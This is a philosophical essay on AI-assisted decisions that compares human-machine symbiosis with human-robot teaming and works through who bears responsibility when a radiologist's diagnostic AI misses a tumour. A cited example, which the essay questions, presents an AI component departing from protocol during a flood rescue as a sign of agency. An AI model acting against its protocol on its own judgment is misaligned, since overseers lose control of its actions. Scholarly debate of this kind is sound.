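# Human-machine symbiosis and human-robot teaming as models of AI-assisted decisions, and who is responsible under each

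## The two models and the kinds of responsibility

Human-machine symbiosis and human-robot teaming are two models of how a person makes decisions with the help of a computer or, in recent work, an AI system. In the symbiosis model, person and machine work so closely that they decide as one system. In the team model, the machine is a separate member of a human-led team, with its own role. Engineers use both models to guide design. The models also matter to ethics because each suggests a different place to look for responsibility when a decision turns out badly.

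A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. A radiologist reads scans with the help of an AI system. Her hospital bought the system, its maker updates it every month, and it has adapted to her past readings. The system marks a scan as clear even though the scan shows a tumour. She accepts the result, and the patient goes home without treatment.

### Licklider's symbiosis

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had moved into computing, took the first model, human-machine symbiosis, from biology. His example is a fig tree that only one species of wasp pollinates. The tree needs the wasp to reproduce, and the wasp needs the tree for food because its larva lives and feeds inside the tree's ovary. By his own account, no such partnership between people and computers existed yet, but Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would one day depend on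 each other as closely and together "think as no human brain has ever thought".

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two existing arrangements. In the first, which the engineer J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man", the operator supplies the initiative and direction, and the machine only extends his reach or sharpens his sight, so the system contains just one organism. In the second, engineers meant to automate a system completely but could not, so people stay on to do whatever the machine cannot. Licklider wanted two unlike partners, each doing what the other does badly. He thought this partnership might be temporary, since machines could eventually outdo the brain at most things, but that it might last ten years or five hundred.

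The computers of 1960 were no use for symbiosis. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with one. The commander formulates his problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and waits until next week for 47 seconds of calculation and a twenty-foot printout, by which time the battle is over. A symbiotic machine would keep pace with a person's thinking and help him find the right question as well as the answer.

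To see how much a machine could contribute, Licklider kept a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking for information, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. When he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise, he found that no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours making the figures comparable, and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed that he had been choosing his problems, to an embarrassing extent, by how much clerical work they involved. Licklider admitted that a record of one person, kept by himself, was weak evidence, but it explains the division of labour he proposed, because most of what filled his day was work that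 machines do well.

In Licklider's division of work, people set the goals, "at least in the early years". They also think of hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge what the machine produces and handle very improbable events. The machine turns hypotheses into models and tests them, runs simulations, transforms data and does the routine work between decisions. It can also make elementary evaluations of a proposed course of action when a statistical analysis is possible. Licklider gave it "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching. The radiologist's system does little besides these two tasks, so practice here has moved a long way from his plan.

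Licklider thought an analyst would sometimes find it hard to separate the person's contribution to a decision from the computer's. For example, both might look for precedents, and the computer might then suggest the course of action that the person's intuition already favoured. The missed tumour presents the same difficulty, with a complication Licklider did not consider. The system has adapted to the radiologist's earlier readings, so its agreement with her may simply reflect her own habits.

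People and machines can be coupled more or less tightly. Flemisch and Baltzer (2022), in *Are Rider-Horse or Centaurs intelligent Human Systems Integration?*, compared a rider and horse, who can separate and each carry on, with a centaur, whose two halves cannot. Satellite navigation falls between the two, since a driver can still find the way without it, but heavy use can weaken that skill. Some philosophers propose an even tighter coupling than the centaur's and count certain devices as part of the user's own mind. Flemisch and Baltzer also observed that engineers have mostly borrowed only the beneficial kind of symbiosis from biology. Biological symbiosis also includes parasitism, so calling a person and a machine symbiotic leaves open whether the person benefits.

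### The machine as a team member

The team model starts from research on human teams. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) reviewed attempts to extend that research to machines that can make decisions independently of human control. They illustrate the difference between a tool and a teammate with the example of a pilot. He readily relies on an autopilot, and sets a heading much as one picks a floor in a lift. But he would probably recoil if asked to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of his trusted wingman. His safety depends on a sophisticated machine in both cases, but he can easily verify what the autopilot is doing, whereas with the drone he has to give up control and count on its help.

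Lyons and colleagues name five essential elements of such a team. The machine needs agency, by which they mean the capability and authority to act when and how it chooses. It must communicate, and its messages must let the human understand its intent, that is, what it is about to do and for what goal. Human and machine need shared mental models, or roughly the same picture of the task, of each other's strengths and weaknesses, and of who does what. Their work must also be interdependent, meaning that they pursue a shared goal and each relies on the other for part of the job.

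How much agency a machine needs to count as a teammate is disputed. Lyons and colleagues concede that, because machines are deterministic and run on algorithms, the line between automation and autonomy "lies in the eye of the human beholder". In a study they describe, only about a third of workers regarded the technologies they considered intelligent as teammates. The radiologist's system is a borderline case. It supports one person in her own task, a role that the review associates with older decision-support systems. The review reserves teaming for machines that act as equal members or support the team as a whole. Calling this system a team member therefore stretches the term, though less so as such systems take on more of the reading.

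"Robot" often includes software in this field, so a team member need not have a body. In one experiment that Lyons and colleagues report, a computer program took one of the three jobs in a simulated drone crew (pilot, navigator and sensor operator). Crews with this "synthetic teammate" did as well as crews of only human novices, but they tended to volunteer less information. Lyons and colleagues take this and a related experiment to suggest that such teams need shared mental models.

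The version of the model examined here adds a human leader to the five elements. The leader sets the team's goal, supervises the machine and can overrule or stop it. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has defended this version, which also has roots in engineering. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) cites seven principles of teamwork that other researchers had worked out with the crews of nuclear power plants. One is team leadership, "normally by a human, but this may change in the future".

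### Where the two models overlap

Symbiosis and teaming began as overlapping ideas. Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would "with a colleague whose competence supplements your own". He pictured a man sketching graphs for the machine and correcting its data, as he might with another engineer who also drew precisely and calculated very fast. Fifty-five years later, Abbass and colleagues used "symbiosis" for a network of human-machine teams, in which each node is a human or a machine and each link is a relationship between two of them. They describe teams whose members delegate risky tasks to one another "seamlessly and symbiotically". But the members stay distinct, because one hands over a task and another accepts or refuses it.

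The vocabulary has not settled since. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, reviews sixty years of the field and traces the idea of the machine as teammate to Licklider, and the opposing idea of the computer as a tool under human control to a 1962 report by the engineer Douglas Engelbart. Tong rightly complains that writers use "symbiotic" and "augmented" intelligence interchangeably. But Tong's own usage also shifts, from symbiosis as work with a colleague to a "unitary" agency in which the AI has become an internal component of the person's thinking. Tong also calls Licklider's partnership "co-equal", which is hard to reconcile with Licklider's paper, in which people set the goals and judge the results.

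Comparing the models therefore requires a sharper distinction than the one in the literature. From here on, symbiosis means a single system, which has no ranks within it, and the team model means several members with a human leader. Licklider's own proposal falls between the two because it combines very tight coupling with human control of the goals. The distinction is still worth making, since it bears on responsibility. Someone who regards the radiologist and her software as one system will ask what the pair did, while someone who regards them as a team will ask what the radiologist did as its leader and whether she was in a position to lead.

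### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible", like "symbiosis", has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four in 1968. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, complain that debates about AI rarely respect such distinctions, and an argument that seems to be about who deserves blame is often about who should pay or who should explain.

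Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind, and it does not imply that anyone did wrong. A storm can be causally responsible for a collapsed roof. The system's mark, the radiologist's acceptance of it and the hospital's purchase of the system all contributed to the tumour being missed, and the latest monthly update may have contributed too.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, and it exists before anything goes wrong. A radiologist has to read scans carefully, a maker should test its updates, and a hospital should find out what it is buying. Abbass and colleagues assign such duties to both sides of any delegation. Whoever hands over a task must make sure that the other party can do it, and whoever takes it on, even a machine, must communicate its abilities. It is reasonable to design machines to do this, but a machine has a duty only in the sense that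 it has a function, as a smoke alarm does. Abbass and colleagues also remark that when a machine fails, people distrust its producer.

An agent is morally responsible if it is a fit target of blame or praise. Only moral agents, which can understand reasons and answer to them, can be morally responsible. Most philosophers deny that current computers are moral agents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, last revised February 2023). An AI system may still be a minimal agent, which pursues goals in response to its surroundings, as a dog does. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that we should hold artificial agents accountable but not responsible, much as an owner corrects a dog. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson objected that this draws attention away from the people who build and use the machines.

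Legal responsibility, or liability, is the duty to compensate for a harm or to undergo punishment for it. It often accompanies moral blame, but under strict liability a court may order a company to pay without finding that anyone was at fault.

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to others and to accept the consequences. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because she reached it with an AI system whose workings nobody can explain to her. She owes the patient an explanation even if she was careful. They treat the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a public forum separately, because an agency's reliance on a private firm's software weakens it in a different way. They also include a forward-looking kind of responsibility, the duty to ensure that the systems one designs or uses do not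 damage other people's rights and interests.

### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

A person is morally to blame for an outcome only if she had some control over it and knew, or could reasonably have known, what her action might lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists freedom to choose as a further condition of moral responsibility. That freedom can count as part of control, because a person who acts under coercion does not control what she does in the sense that matters for blame.

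What someone could reasonably have known changes with experience. The encyclopedia gives the example of a programmer who released an experimental worm, a piece of code that copies itself, onto the internet, where it multiplied much faster than he had expected. Such programs were new then, so it was debatable whether he had been negligent. Nobody would now accept the excuse that he could not have foreseen this. For doctors and hospitals that use AI, each well-known failure similarly weakens the defence that they could not have known. The radiologist was free to reject the mark, so she had some control over the reading. What she could have known depends on details that the case leaves open, such as whether the maker told the hospital what the last update had changed.

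Sometimes nobody seems to meet the conditions. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this situation its name. The ethicist John Danaher described the paper in The Irish Times (2023) as "an obscure article in an obscure journal", but it now has a large literature around it. The argument begins with ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what a device will do, which passes control, and responsibility with it, from the maker to the operator. With a candle, common knowledge serves the same purpose as a manual, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is at fault, because people don't expect candles to explode.

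This arrangement no longer works for a learning machine, because the machine changes the rules it acts on after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss a meeting at considerable financial cost. The maker could not have predicted this, since the lift's behaviour depended on what it had learned in the building. The failure is not quite a defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but he notes that the moral question about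 the lift remains even where the law would hold no one liable.

That definition requires that somebody ought to be responsible. If a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute radio delay, nobody is responsible, and Matthias accepts this. Society bears the cost of such accidents through taxes or insurance. Learning machines worry him more because they are spreading and society will not give them up, so harms for which nobody is responsible threaten the moral order and the basis of liability law. That is a good reason to care about how many such cases there are, but it does not show that somebody ought to be to blame in any particular one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give reasons that also apply to single cases: people who can count on an excuse have less incentive to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

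One of Matthias's examples, a system that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in biopsy images, is close to the radiologist's case. Its designers built it to err towards false alarms rather than missed cancers. Matthias rejected the suggestion that a human expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. The system was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and he thought that nobody would need it where an expert was available to supervise it. The hospital in the invented case needs both the machine and the radiologist, who was present and had the last word. If there is a responsibility gap in her case, it would have to come from limits on what an expert working beside such a machine can control and know.

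It can also be unclear who is responsible when a machine doesn't learn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the gap Matthias described a culpability gap, and they point out that bureaucracies and companies produced such gaps long before AI. So many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to tell who was responsible for what, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients within two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, the testing was inadequate, the interface was bad, and nobody followed up the accident reports properly. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she had got used to ignoring them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. Nobody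 did anything wrong in Matthias's lift example, whereas several people did with the Therac-25, and perhaps none of their failings would have been fatal without the others. A maker, a hospital and a radiologist all contributed to the missed tumour, so her case could turn out to be of either kind.

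## Who is responsible when person and machine count as one system

Under symbiosis, it is hard to say where the system's advice ends and a radiologist's own judgement begins in a report she signs. Suppose the system marks each scan as clear or suspicious before she opens it. The mark affects where she looks and for how long, and months of use have taught her which marks are usually false alarms. When she overrules a mark, her correction goes back into the system and slightly changes how it marks later scans.

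*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (*Philosophies*, 2025) also uses a radiologist to illustrate this mutual adaptation. It contrasts two ways of combining a person with a machine. In "weak equivalence", their processes run side by side, as when the radiologist receives a second opinion after writing down her own. In "strong equivalence", constant feedback in both directions joins the two processes into one. Only strong equivalence is symbiosis in the sense used here. With general-purpose assistants, the user does much of the adapting. Stockman, in *Generative AI and the Ethical Risks Associated with Human-Computer Symbiosis*, points to the many guides that teach people how to phrase requests to a chatbot.

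How tightly a person and a machine are coupled may be measurable. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) suggests using the mutual information between their decisions over many interactions, meaning how much one could infer about one series of decisions from the other. The paper does not test this measure, which would need a baseline. Two good radiologists who had never met would also agree about most scans, because most scans have a right answer. To detect coupling, one would have to compare the readings a radiologist makes with the system to those she would have made without it.

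### When a device is part of a mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a device can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who carries a notebook everywhere and writes in it whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as another person would recall it. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the address in the notebook is one of Otto's beliefs. The notebook meets four conditions: it is constantly available, Otto can easily access its contents, he automatically endorses what he finds there, and he endorsed it at some time in the past.

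Some AI systems do well on most of these conditions. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who always has a navigation app switched on and does not question it as long as everything seems to be going well. She gets round the city very competently with the app but would have almost no idea of the way without it. She always has it available, can consult it easily and believes it automatically. The radiologist's system is also available whenever she reads scans at this hospital, though not if she moves to another one or the maker's servers fail. She can take in a mark at a glance, but she cannot inspect whatever produced it, whereas Otto can read everything in his notebook.

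The condition of automatic endorsement is more awkward, because the radiologist's job includes checking the system's marks. If she checks them properly, she does not endorse them automatically, so the system is not part of her mind. It qualifies once she stops checking, which her colleagues would regard as a lapse. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias.

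Past endorsement is the hardest condition for an AI system to meet. Otto wrote the address down because he believed it, but nobody had endorsed the verdict on this patient's scan before the system produced it. The radiologist has approved of the system in general, and her past readings helped shape it, but that is closer to trusting a colleague than to remembering something. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether past endorsement was necessary. A defender of symbiosis has good reason to drop the condition, since otherwise no machine that produces new answers could be part of anyone's mind.

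Dropping conditions leads to a problem philosophers call cognitive bloat. The *Philosophies* article imagines a scholar who writes a paper with constant help from Google and Wikipedia. If making a useful contribution were enough, her mind would extend to servers she has never seen, which the article calls absurd. It proposes counting a component only if it is inseparable from, and indispensable to, the way the whole system processes information. The taxi driver's app seems to pass this test. The radiologist can read a scan unaided, so her system fails, unless she has used it for so long that her own skill has decayed. The test therefore seems to imply, oddly, that losing a skill can enlarge someone's mind.

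In one respect, an AI system is a better candidate than a notebook for being part of a person's mind. The philosopher Robert Rupert objected to Clark and Chalmers that memories and notebooks work too differently to belong to the same kind. For example, old memories interfere with new ones, but old notebook entries don't affect new ones. The *Philosophies* article replies that this objection loses its force with AI, because the user's feedback keeps reshaping the system while the system's output changes how the user thinks.

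### AI extenders and the proposals of 2026

José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold applied the idea of the extended mind to AI in 2019. As Telakivi and colleagues explain their proposal, an AI extender is an AI system that gives its user a new mental ability by becoming part of her thinking. A delivery robot is not an extender, because it acts on its own. Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[E] for an agent A whose extender E is part of her, and A+E for a group in which A and E are separate members. A[E] is a single agent, so a person who uses an extender is not collaborating with anyone, and the arrangement is symbiosis rather than a team.

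Gutoreva and colleagues propose "symbiotic cognition", in which a person and an AI system form one unit for gaining knowledge and each constrains the other. The division of labour resembles Licklider's, with people in charge of the goals, except that pattern recognition is now one of the machine's main contributions. Gutoreva and colleagues think safety researchers should design the pair so that each side regulates the other, instead of treating AI as an outside agent to control. They argue that supervision requires a person who can judge the machine independently, and that a machine that restructures how that person thinks removes this independence. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the framework. They also mainly had chatbots in mind, so it may not apply to a narrow system such as the radiologist's.

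Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, uses "symbiotic" for a different arrangement. Ferreira, who works for the company Wyrde AI, imagines a personal assistant that accompanies its user all day. Within a few minutes it picks up a critical warning from a system at her work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that she has not moved for hours. It must decide which of these justifies an interruption. A mandate entitles it to make this decision. This is a standing authorisation that sets out what the assistant may do on her behalf and that she can revoke. Ferreira calls the person or organisation that holds the mandate the principal. The coupling is close because the assistant continuously follows the principal's situation and estimates her condition. But one party authorises and another acts, so this is A+E in Hernández-Orallo and Vold's notation.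 The proposal is purely theoretical.

The mandate is still useful for thinking about responsibility because it separates the principal's power to end the agent's authority to act on the principal's behalf from the power of the owner, who keeps the agent running, to shut it down. A vendor may therefore operate an agent under a customer's mandate. Ferreira holds the principal answerable for the agent's behaviour while the mandate is in force, and the owner answerable when there is no mandate. In the radiologist's case, the principal would probably be the hospital, and the radiologist would only be the person who gives the system tasks.

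### The user bears all of it

If the machine is part of the user, its mistakes are the user's own. When a doctor misremembers a dose, people don't divide the blame between her and her memory. On this view, a radiologist who misses a tumour while using diagnostic software is likewise responsible for the whole error, because the software counts as part of her mind. The view leaves no responsibility gap, and it stops people from using a machine as an excuse.

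Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, gives this view some support. He argues that AI extends human action, because people use it to carry out their purposes, and that it is neither a mere tool nor a subject in its own right. He wants ethics to consider this everyday use as well as the experts who design the systems. But on his account, some of the purposes come from people other than the user. A neural network learns from data that carry the meanings, intentions and biases of many people, and anyone who publishes text online may be contributing to that data. If the radiologist's system extends human agency, it extends the agency of the doctors who labelled its training scans as well as her own, so she is not necessarily the only person responsible for the result.

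People are also not fully responsible for everything that happens inside their own heads. Telakivi and colleagues describe Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates during attacks of anxiety. His coach praises him when he manages to stay calm and tends not to blame him when he fails, attributing the behaviour to the condition. Although the condition is part of Ilari rather than a device, it still counts as an excuse because he has so little control over it. Control and knowledge therefore seem to matter as much for a person's own mental processes as for external devices. If the system counted as part of the radiologist, the missed tumour would be her error, but how much she was to blame would still depend on whether she could have caught it or could have known that this part of her thinking had become unreliable.

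Credit raises the same difficulty. Ilari later gets a smartwatch that detects an approaching attack and reminds him how to calm down, and his behaviour improves. Telakivi and colleagues ask whether he now deserves less praise, because self-control takes him less effort, or just as much, because his intentions were always good. One could ask the same about every tumour the radiologist finds with the system's help. If a hospital credits her with finding those tumours, it will be harder for it to blame the software for the ones that are missed.

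### The pair bears it

In a "many hands" case, many of the people involved in an appalling wrong may each have only a small share of the responsibility. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* discusses whether there is any more responsibility to assign in such a case. Many philosophers believe that groups can be agents in addition to their members, and such an agent might bear the remaining responsibility. A radiologist and her software could then form a hybrid agent, a person and a machine that count as a single agent, and a tumour they missed would be that agent's fault.

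The *Philosophies* article argues that a person and a machine can form a single agent. They must pursue the same goals, each must contribute abilities the other lacks, and their interaction must remain stable and reliable over time. The pair should also be reasonably rational as a unit, so that what it accepts is consistent and what it does fits its goals. The machine does not need to be conscious. Traditional theories of joint action exclude machines from the start because they require each participant to have intentions about what "we" are doing. The article calls this a category mistake and argues that whether a whole is an agent should be judged by what the whole can do, not by what each part is like.

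Its examples are less convincing than its general argument. In one, drones and human operators work together in a flood, and the AI component departs from the protocol to put evacuation first. The article treats this as a sign of genuine agency, but a program that gave enough weight to saving lives would do the same, whether or not it formed an agent with the operators. The article is also inconsistent about medicine. In one passage, diagnostic AI reaches only weak equivalence because it cannot understand a patient's feelings or circumstances, but in another, the radiologist and her system are a model of integration. It is therefore uncertain whether the pair in the present case would qualify.

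Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä deny that a hybrid agent could be morally responsible. Their argument begins with ordinary human groups, which they discuss in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). People create a group for some purpose, and that purpose becomes the core of the group's values. The group can act only through its members, and each member keeps control of what he does on its behalf. A committee may reach a position that is not simply the sum of its members' opinions, but it does so because the members set up a procedure that produces such results. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that the members are ultimately responsible and that it would be unfair to hold the group itself responsible.

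A robot can act without continuous human control, so Hakli and Mäkelä need a different argument to show that it is not responsible. They base it on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but, after years of reflection, values many other things more. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life on reflection. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are alike in every relevant respect, because Beth got her values through brainwashing. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots lack autonomy for a similar reason. Even a robot that learns must start with some goal that engineers gave it, such as a reward to maximise, and it cannot get rid of that goal. It would therefore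 lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, even if engineers built in every other capacity of a moral agent.

An obvious objection is that genes and upbringing shape people too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the difference lies in the kind of influence. They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who grows up with his father's values and becomes a mercenary, but later rejects those values and turns to peace activism. Their reply would be weaker if a robot could do something similar. This hardly matters for the missed tumour, because even without the comparison to brainwashing, it is clear that software for reading scans is not a moral agent.

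In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä reject Christian Neuhäuser's suggestion that a machine could be partly responsible as a relatively autonomous part of a hybrid agent, a group made up of people and machines. They argue that if a robot cannot be a moral agent, it cannot be partly responsible either. This seems right, because someone who is unfit for blame does not become partly blameworthy by joining a group. Hakli and Mäkelä also deny that the hybrid as a whole could be responsible, and their earlier reasoning about groups suggests why. When a radiologist works with a machine, for example, people set the pair's purpose, and the report on the scan takes effect only when the radiologist signs it.

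The two sides disagree about whether the standing of a whole depends on the nature and history of its parts. Hakli and Mäkelä think it does, while the *Philosophies* article rejects that assumption as a mistake. But both conclusions could be right, because the article defends collective agency and leaves open how responsibility should be distributed. The person and machine together might be an agent in the minimal sense, as a dog is, without being a moral agent. The article also holds that the human keeps control over the system's goals, which distinguishes its hybrid agents from organisms, whose cells have no such control. This helps Hakli and Mäkelä, because in their argument about groups, that kind of control places responsibility with the members.

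Blaming a pair is also difficult in practice. Hakli and Mäkelä mention Robert Sparrow's view that it makes sense to hold someone responsible only if reward and punishment are at least conceivable. A company has money, records and a future, so one can fine it or make it reform. The radiologist and her software own nothing jointly that anyone could take away, and the pair ceases to exist when she changes jobs. Treating moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility, which a pair can certainly have, would avoid this problem, but then a storm could also be morally responsible for a collapsed roof.

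Treating the pair as one system does help show what its members and their employer could have known. The *Philosophies* article points out that a hybrid system can be predictable over many cases even if it is unpredictable in any one of them. Its example is a diagnostic pair that is right 99.5 per cent of the time, misses a disease in 0.4 per cent of cases and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent. A hospital with such figures would know to expect about four misses in every thousand readings, although nobody could know which four. It could not claim that a miss was unforeseeable, and it would owe patients some way of catching those cases or a good reason for accepting them.

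### The user's responsibility shrinks

Telakivi and colleagues hold that an AI extender can change its user's moral standing. On their account, a moral agent must be able to choose freely, be able to work out what she ought to do in the light of moral reasons, and be motivated and able to act on her conclusion. People have these abilities to different degrees and in different situations, so an extender can increase or reduce the range of things its user is responsible for.

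Three of the invented users in Telakivi and colleagues' paper benefit from a device. Riku wants to take other people's feelings into account but cannot recognise them. A helmet that reads emotions from faces and voices lets him do so, and he becomes responsible for behaviour he used to have an excuse for. Mari cannot choose freely because of a severe personality disorder, and a wearable device improves her control over her impulses. Lisa is depressed and cannot bring herself to do what she knows is right until a pump releases chemicals that raise her motivation. Telakivi and colleagues concede that motivation is harder to supply than the other two abilities.

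Three more users were moral agents to begin with, but their devices undermine that agency. Reko lets an assistant arrange his days until his choices come from the device rather than from him. Sari buys a "moral enhancer" to relieve her of difficult decisions and finds that she no longer cares about doing what it recommends. Jari's memory enhancer sometimes gives him vivid images of events that never took place, and he starts to base his moral thinking on them. Jari is the closest to the radiologist. His reasoning may be sound, but he reasons from falsehoods, as she does once the mark has led her to see the scan as clear. Unlike Jari, who may have nothing to check a false memory against, she had the tumour on her screen.

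Gutoreva and colleagues describe how a machine could shape the radiologist's judgement before she begins to deliberate. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Chiriatti and colleagues have added a "System 0", in which an AI system filters and arranges information before the person consciously considers it. For example, a recommendation algorithm infers what someone likes and selects what they see next. If the "clear" mark makes the radiologist search a scan less thoroughly without her noticing, she has lost some control over the reading, although she was free to reject the mark. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet tested System 0 directly.

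Even if the mechanism is real, influence of this kind does not automatically reduce responsibility. A referral letter that mentions a persistent cough also directs a radiologist's attention before she has thought about the scan, and she is still responsible for reading it. Her responsibility depends on whether she could notice the influence and correct for it. Gutoreva and colleagues report a distinction between deferring to a machine too often overall and deferring about as often as one should but in the wrong cases. The radiologist can correct a general habit of deferring too much. Picking out the individual scans on which the system is wrong is harder, and she may have nothing to go by. To that extent, she is less responsible for this miss.

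The radiologist's responsibility may shrink further because she did not choose the system. Telakivi and colleagues say that moral judgement in the harmful cases depends on whether the person decided to use the device and knew the risks. They add that such devices become hard to avoid as more of society relies on them, and hard to give up once unused skills have decayed. In the radiologist's case, the hospital made much of that choice. But responsibility that she loses does not automatically pass to somebody else. The hospital is to blame only for what it controlled and could have known, and if it also acted reasonably, some of the responsibility may fall to no one.

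### When the maker changes the system overnight

If the system is part of the radiologist's mind, the maker's monthly updates change part of her mind, perhaps overnight and without her knowledge. Holding the user responsible for everything would then overlook the company that made the change, because the part it altered counts as part of her. On this view, a company would bear less responsibility as it coupled its product more tightly to its users.

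Beth's story further weakens this position. Mele denies that Beth is autonomous because the dean changed her from outside and without her knowledge. Someone who believes that the software is part of the radiologist's mind should therefore regard a secret update as manipulation. That belief was meant to make the radiologist fully responsible, but here it gives a strong reason to excuse her and to ask whether whoever carried out the update is responsible.

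The comparison with Beth is imperfect. The brainwashers replaced her whole order of values, while the radiologist can ignore a mark, and an update normally changes how a system detects things, not what anyone cares about. But detection also involves values, because the system needs a threshold for calling a scan suspicious. If the maker raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, the system will usually miss more tumours, so the maker has changed how much a missed tumour matters relative to an unnecessary follow-up. A radiologist who relies on the marks accepts that trade-off without having chosen it.

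Ferreira's mandate solves only part of the problem. The principal can revoke it, and Ferreira requires every agent to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down, so the company can at least be identified. But a principal will not revoke a mandate over a change she does not know about. And if the principal is answerable while the mandate is in force, a vendor could alter the agent and leave its customer to answer for the consequences, unless the mandate also limits what the vendor may change.

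Telakivi and colleagues offer the best reply for a defender of symbiosis. They argue that being part of a cognitive system is different from being part of an agent, so software could be part of the process that produces a reading without being part of the person responsible for it. They use this distinction to explain why people judge their two sets of cases differently. Riku's helmet helps to make him a moral agent in situations where he was not one before, so it is natural to count the helmet as part of the agent. Jari was already a moral agent, and the enhancer gets in his way. A defender could apply the same distinction to the radiologist's system, which supported her judgement for months and then obstructed it after a bad update.

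This reply could tempt people to count a machine as part of themselves when it succeeds and as outside interference when it fails. To prevent that, the test must not depend on the outcome. Telakivi and colleagues ask whether the device supports or undermines the capacities that make someone a moral agent. This test works well for Riku and Jari but less well for the radiologist, because the update did not change her capacity for moral reasoning. It may have damaged her knowledge of the system, since she had learned when to distrust its marks and that knowledge could go out of date overnight. A defender might therefore say that an update breaks the coupling, and that the system is an unfamiliar tool again until she has learned its new errors.

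The defender can also point out that holding the maker responsible does not require excusing the user. Someone who tampers with another person's memory is responsible for that, whatever the victim goes on to do. If software can be part of a mind, changing it without notice is arguably worse than selling a faulty tool, and companies that make tightly coupled systems owe their users more warning than other manufacturers do. This position is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that the user alone is responsible, and the boundary of the mind no longer determines who is responsible. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, whom Telakivi and colleagues cite, similarly hold that the biggest open questions about responsibility and manipulation remain the same whether a device is part of the mind or merely acts on it.

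Responsibility for the missed tumour then depends on what the maker changed and whom it told. If the maker raised the threshold in the last update without telling anyone, the radiologist was relying on experience that the update had made out of date, and most of the responsibility lies with the maker. If the maker warned the hospital and nobody there passed the warning on, much of it lies with the hospital. If the warning reached the radiologist and she went on accepting the software's marks as before, she is largely responsible for missing a tumour that was visible on her screen, whether or not the software was part of her mind.

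## What carries over from human teams to teams with machines

In the team model, the radiologist's software is something like a subordinate colleague, separate from her. What she can expect of it depends on how fully a machine can take part in teamwork. People who work together commit to a goal, keep each other informed and learn what to expect of each other. Engineers have built substitutes for most of these habits.

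*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, gives an early list of what a machine needs to work as a teammate. For example, the machine must model its teammates' intentions, behave predictably, accept direction, make its own state and intentions obvious, and help negotiate goals. The list is based on what Klein and colleagues called the Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to pursue a shared goal and repair misunderstandings along the way. They did not expect machines to enter into this agreement as fully as people do.

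Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass went further in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), arguing that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people would therefore find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. They wanted designers to look for other ways of organising groups of people and robots. The evidence for their prediction about people is mixed. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, cite an earlier review that reports lower trust and weaker shared understanding in teams with an AI member than in human-only teams. But Stowers, Brady and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams*, note that people tend to judge a sufficiently intelligent machine much as they judge each other, and look for human likeness that may not be there. Some people may therefore accept a machine as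 a teammate before it can act as one.

### Joint intention

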